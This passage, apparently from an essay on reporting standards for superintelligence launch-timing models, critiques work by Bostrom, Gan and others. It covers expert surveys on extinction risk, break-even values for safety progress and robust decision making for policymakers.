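Bostrom's great strength is that he prints the formulas for every version of his model in seven appendices, so a reader who knows some algebra can recompute many of the entries. He also gives sources for his life expectancies and tries a second utility curve. The model of safety tests is harder to check because a reader would need to write a substantial program to reproduce the results, so public code would help most here.

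His abstract also says that he sets aside simulation hypotheses and other "arcane considerations", and the paper gives more examples, including digital minds with moral status. This disclosure is useful, but readers need to know that these exclusions also affect the objective. If digital minds count morally, leaving them out is a decision about whose interests matter, just like leaving out future people.

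Gan comes closest to the proposed table of assumptions, with a table that separates the AI Futures Project's judgements from the mathematical forms, the illustrative numbers and the values fitted to match the judgements. It also labels the use of a 12-month pause to represent strict safety rules as a modelling assumption. But it does not sort the assumptions by kind, so the claim that safety knowledge protects every later system appears among the mathematical forms, alongside conveniences such as the curve for the value of customer services. That claim should be more prominent, because the plan to learn first and develop later fails if half of the safety knowledge is lost.

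Gan's abstract also calls the numerical example a "calibrated scenario". Economists calibrate a model by choosing inputs that make it match certain targets, but other readers may think the word means that someone measured the inputs. "A scenario built on one forecasting group's judgements" would be clearer.

Gan's paper reports risk and services separately, which is one of its best features. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the most cautious version of the plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 8 percent for the version that loses the least service, but customers lose about three times as much service over five years. Combining the two measures into a single score would require weighing catastrophe against lost service, and would hide that moral choice from the reader.

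Gan also reports how the results change if the final stage of development takes 36 months instead of 18. All but one of the paper's main comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the effect of a risk ceiling when research is half as productive as assumed. The ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the original scenario but lowers it by 0.3 points in the slower one. Authors should also report results that keep their direction but change greatly in size, as Gan does. Under the most cautious plan, customers' loss of services rises from 13 to 43 percent, which could matter more to a regulator than the reversal.

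A check can also look more reassuring than it is. Gan replaces the 75 percent risk at full speed with 25, 10 and 5 percent and finds that the required productivity of safety research stays the same, because the ceiling tightens in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102 when the risk is 25 percent. Gan explains this and says the paper does not study a fixed ceiling. By Gan's formula, keeping the original ceiling would lower the minimum productivity that any rule needs from 57 to about 35 percent of the assumed value. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project does would therefore find the original promises much easier to keep.

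### Rewriting a headline

Bostrom's abstract includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". It does not say how high, how often, for whom or compared with what. A version that carries its conditions might read:

> To give people alive today the most expected years of life, the world should launch superintelligence once the risk that it causes extinction falls to between 11 and 19 percent. To protect humanity's long-term future, it should wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent. Both figures assume that no rival can launch first and that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, which nobody has measured. The 11 to 19 percent range also assumes that a successful launch would end ageing. The 1 percent figure also assumes that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

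The range in the first sentence comes from two ways of modelling death. Assuming a constant death rate gives 19 percent, while assuming everyone dies at 80 gives 11 or 12 percent, depending on the starting risk. The second sentence uses Binder's formula because Bostrom's paper has no impersonal version.

The new version is much longer than the old claim, and Bostrom's abstract has only about 100 words. To make room, he would have to drop the surgery comparison or the slogan. That would be a loss to readers, since both are easy to remember, but either could go in the introduction, where there is space to explain it.

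### Ritual, rough ideas and selective quotation

Critics of reporting standards worry that authors will learn to fill in the boxes without thinking, and the record of CHEERS gives this worry some support. An author could add a bland paragraph on limitations, choose a second objective that hardly differs from the first, and claim to have met the standard. Reviewers can make this harder by recomputing one reversal value and asking for the least favourable result. They could do little to check a statement that the author "considered uncertainty". No checklist will fully prevent a determined author from choosing easy checks.

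A long list could also discourage people from sharing rough ideas. Binder published his model as a forum post, and later authors still use its formula. If he had needed a code archive and a grid of results first, he might never have posted it. Stronger claims should require fuller reporting. Someone who sketches an idea need only state the objective and which conclusions the model cannot support, and can mark the other items "Not reported". Someone who recommends a date, or says that the result bears on chip exports or taxes, should report every item.

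People often copy abstracts word for word, as Marginal Revolution did with Bostrom's, so authors have considerable control over what spreads. They can put the objective before the recommendation in the same sentence, as in the rewritten claim. No standard can stop readers from quoting selectively, but anyone who drops the objective then has to cut the start of the sentence, which others can easily point out.

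### When checking a model becomes cheap

AI has made much of this work easier. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan directed the work, checked the output and takes responsibility for it. Such a disclosure helps outside checkers decide where to look, though they should test the algebra and code no matter who wrote them.

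Authors now have less excuse for running only a few checks. Gan compares six rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, including some where it is weaker or its lessons fade. Minimum compute shares lower the risk of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A risk ceiling lowers that risk by 74 points in one version and raises it by 24 in another. Reporting only one version could have made the ceiling look excellent or dangerous, depending on which one was chosen.

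It is easier to mislead readers when analysis takes little effort. An author could ask an AI system for 1,000 versions of a model and publish only the 20 that agree. Authors should therefore say how many versions they ran and how they chose the ones in the paper. They could also post an analysis plan before they start, which matters more when extra attempts are so easy to run.

Outside checkers no longer need to be skilled programmers, because they can give an AI system the formulas and ask it to rebuild the model, recompute the tables and try another objective. This works best when the paper describes the model as fully as ODD requires, since an AI system that has to guess a missing step may build a different model. A checker who reports an error should also publish their code. Otherwise, the author may spend days answering a criticism caused by a bug in the checker's code.

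Agreement between an author and a checker is weaker evidence if both rely on the same AI system, because it may make the same mistake twice. Recalculating the result with a different method is a better test. Gan calculated the benefit of pauses with an exact formula and again with a step-by-step simulation, and the results agreed to within a billionth. Gan also searched for the best starting date on a grid of 361 dates and then on one of 721, and the answer barely changed.

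These checks can show that the author solved the model correctly, but not that safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger each month, as Gan's scenario assumes, or 10 percent each year. Researchers would have to study safety research itself to learn how quickly it reduces the danger.

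## How much weight should a policymaker give a timing model?

An author can report a timing model fully, solve it correctly and still recommend a bad date. Users can check most forecasts by comparing them with what happened. For example, a weather service that gives a 20 percent chance of rain on hundreds of days can count how many of those days were wet. Users can't check a timing model this way, because a launch of superintelligence happens only once.

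A successful launch would be only weak evidence about how risky it had been. Suppose an official thinks a launch is equally likely to carry a 2 percent risk or a 20 percent risk. If the launch goes well, the official should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 55 percent. Officials therefore have to judge the model before the launch, without a record of results.

### Adequate for what?

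The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. This depends on the users and their methods as well as the model, since very accurate equations can be useless to someone who cannot follow them. Climate scientists already do this. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

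Direct tests are possible when people use a model repeatedly, for example to predict the output of a wind farm. Scientists who model how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident don't wait for an accident to test the model, but test it on other materials in other places. Parker warns that such tests give only weak support if the ground near the reactor is more complex than at the test sites. The cases available for comparison with a launch of superintelligence are much less similar to it. Records of new medicines could show how much trials make a release safer, but a superintelligence could kill people who never used it, which a bad medicine does not do.

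One of Parker's examples is a model of the Rhine delta that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies up to 2100. They could not yet check its projections against what would happen, so they compared parts of the model with past observations and asked experts whether changes to the dikes had plausible effects in the model. They wanted only to screen and rank policies, which requires less accuracy than predicting a particular flood. When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for a less demanding purpose that is still useful.

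An easier use for a timing model is to find out why advisers disagree. If one recommends waiting eight years and another recommends 29, comparing their inputs might show that they share an objective and disagree only about the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. They can then stop arguing about ethics and consult people who study pandemics and nuclear war. The model is adequate for this if it includes the advisers' real reasons. If one of them mainly objects to a launch without public consent, and the model leaves that out, they will consult the wrong experts.

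A timing model can also rule out an argument. In Bostrom's basic model, an immediate launch is best for people alive today if the risk is 50 percent and safety research removes only 1 percent of it a year. High launch risk alone therefore doesn't justify waiting, and the case for delay also needs a premise about how much the wait would reduce the risk. If research removes 10 percent a year, some delay is better in the same model even though people die in the meantime, so those deaths alone don't show that waiting is wrong. An official can accept both points without believing any of the numbers, although the conclusion of either argument could still be true for other reasons.

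Setting a date is much harder because it requires good evidence for the inputs that affect the date. Without that evidence, a recommended date deserves almost no weight on its own.

### Expert opinion on launch risk

Modellers have good records for death rates, but for launch risk they can only turn to opinion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

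In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues. According to its *FAQ*, it paid people to respond and left risk out of the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a newer source, a panel of 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard, and *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes the forecasting website Metaculus as of March 2026.

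| Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer | How they came to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording | 15 percent of those contacted |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10 percent of people within five years | Median of 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030, 2 percent if slowly | Organisers chose the panel |
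| Harvard audience | Almost the same as for AI Impacts | Median between 40 and 60 percent | Chose to attend an event on the subject |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean of 5 percent, about 3 points of it from AI | Chose to forecast |

The answers vary widely even within one group. On one version of the AI Impacts question, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, because some respondents gave much higher figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. It also reports that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

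Only 15 percent of the researchers responded, and the worried ones might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being overrepresented, but it also means that people who had hardly considered the subject had the same median as respondents overall.

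O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for such probabilities because they hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. They analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3 percent of the 99,516 invitations. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts every survey that someone started. The result is compatible with a 5 percent median, since a researcher may think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

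Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure the starting risk that a timing model needs, which is the chance that a launch today would cause a catastrophe. Respondents estimate the chance that a catastrophe will happen at all, after whatever delay and safety research they expect. An official who used their answer as the starting risk would count that research twice. Suppose a respondent expects a launch in 15 years and safety progress of 10 percent a year, and puts the risk at 5 percent. Those answers imply that a launch today would carry a 24 percent risk. For people alive today, the basic model recommends launching immediately if the starting risk is 5 percent, but waiting two and a half years if it is 24 percent.

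The choice between mean and median matters too. If the rate of safety progress is known, the expected result of any given wait is linear in the starting risk, so a planner who trusts all respondents equally should use the mean. If the AI Impacts answers did describe a launch today, Binder's formula would give a wait of 16 years from the median and 27 from the mean, assuming 10 percent yearly safety progress and an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent.

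### Evidence on safety progress

It is hard to see how anyone could fill the gap that Gan points out in measurements of safety research. Researchers can measure how often an AI system breaks its rules in a test, and whether that rate falls. To estimate how much the fall reduces launch risk, they would need to know how failures in tests relate to catastrophes, and there have been no catastrophes to compare them with.

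Gan's figure of 8.3 percent a month depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The same calculation would give 5.8 percent a month if the project had put the reduced risk at 50 percent, and 11 percent a month if it had put it at 30 percent. Two papers with the same model of safety knowledge also use Gan's figure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) fits it to a risk judgment, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the yearly equivalent, a 64 percent fall in hazard. An official who finds the number in all three papers is still relying on one group's judgment.

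The expert panel's forecasts cannot be used to work out a yearly rate of safety progress. The median risk by 2100 is five times as high if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly, and the forecasters agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the scenarios also differ in how capable AI is. In the slow scenario it is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. The gap in risk therefore combines the benefit of extra time with the lower danger of weaker AI.

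### What would have to be true?

An official can use a model without a good estimate of every input. Someone deciding whether to buy a heat pump might calculate that it pays for itself after eight years. They then only have to judge whether they will stay in the house that long. This is break-even analysis, and an official can use reversal values the same way, judging only whether the true value of an input is likely to be above or below the reversal value.

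For a timing model, the most useful break-even value is the rate of safety progress. In the basic model, some waiting is better than launching at once for people alive today if

$$r>\frac{m_0(1-p_0)-m_1}{p_0}.$$

For the long-term future, waiting is worthwhile if $r>h(1-p_0)/p_0$, where $h$ is the yearly extinction hazard from other causes. For both conditions, the table gives the yearly fall in launch risk above which waiting is worthwhile, assuming $h$ is 0.1 percent.

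| Launch risk today | People alive today | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

An official who puts today's risk at 10 percent and cares only about people now alive has to judge whether a year of research would remove at least a fifth of that risk. One who cares about the long-term future has to judge whether it would remove at least 1 percent of it, which is much easier to believe. If both are confident that the true share is between 2 and 15 percent, a better estimate within that range would not change either decision. More research on safety progress would not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about the objective.

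Gan's regulator promises both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. No rule can keep both promises if safety research removes less than about 4.8 percent of later danger a month. The regulator must therefore be able to rule out rates that low, not just have a best guess of 8.3 percent.

These break-even values are only as reliable as the model behind them. Adding a chance that the pause becomes permanent, for example, would raise all the figures in the table. Officials who know the break-even value may also adjust their estimates to get the answer they want, so they should ask for estimates from experts who have not yet seen the table.

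### Plans that do tolerably well

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a US research organisation, set out an approach that became known as robust decision making. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are or how to value the results. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for where it does badly. They then try to improve the plan and show decision-makers the trade-offs between versions.

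Lempert and colleagues object that maximizing expected value requires a single set of probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the plan with the highest expected value may do terribly, and people who reject the probabilities have no reason to accept the plan. Lempert and colleagues would prefer a plan that does tolerably well in many futures, even if it does somewhat worse in the expected one.

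A small example uses the basic model and counts only people alive today. The table shows how much life expectancy each plan loses in each future, compared with the best date for that future.

| Plan | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 5% risk, 10% progress | 95% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 23% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Wait 5 years | 4% | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| Wait 10 years | Under 1% | 13% | 19% | 6% |
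| Wait 20 years | 11% | 26% | 35% | 3% |

If officials will accept a loss of up to 20 percent, only the ten-year wait stays within that limit in all four futures. It does worst when the risk is already low, so officials could improve it by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify an earlier launch.

Defenders of expected value reply that choosing which futures to include still involves judging how likely they are. A wait of about 7.6 years makes the worst loss as small as possible, but leaving out the future with a 95 percent risk shortens that wait to 3.7 years. Leaving it out treats its probability as zero, while including it lengthens the wait even if hardly anyone thinks that future is likely.

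The objection is sound, but Lempert's approach can address it by adding probabilities at the end. Suppose only the last two futures in the table are possible. Waiting ten years is then better on average than launching now if there is more than a 27 percent chance that the 95 percent risk is correct. Officials still have to judge that probability, but they know it is the one that matters and that they only need to decide whether it is above 27 percent.

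### Would it be better to ignore the models?

A policymaker could reasonably refuse to use timing models at all. The most important inputs are guesses, and a formula can make them look like findings. It can also draw attention to whatever is easy to count, such as life-years, and away from consent or the concentration of power. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

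AI Impacts replies that nobody can avoid guessing: "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly." Suppose a minister who has never seen a timing model feels that a five-year pause would be about right. She puts today's launch risk at 50 percent and wants what is best for people now alive. In the basic model, five years is the best wait only if safety research removes about 3 percent or about 37 percent of the remaining risk each year. She would launch at a 43 percent risk in the first case and a 5 percent risk in the second. She cannot tell from intuition which of these she is recommending, and she might be horrified by the first.

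This is a good reason to consult a model, but it does not show that every intuition rests on the same hidden assumptions. The minister may have chosen five years because a treaty would take that long to negotiate, or because she thinks voters should decide first. The model includes neither reason, so it would be a mistake to infer her beliefs about safety research from her choice.

A policymaker could write down her recommendation and reasons before she sees the model's result. If the result differs from her recommendation because the model omits something important, such as a treaty, she has good grounds to keep her recommendation. If it differs because she assumed a rate of safety progress that she cannot defend, she should reconsider her recommendation.
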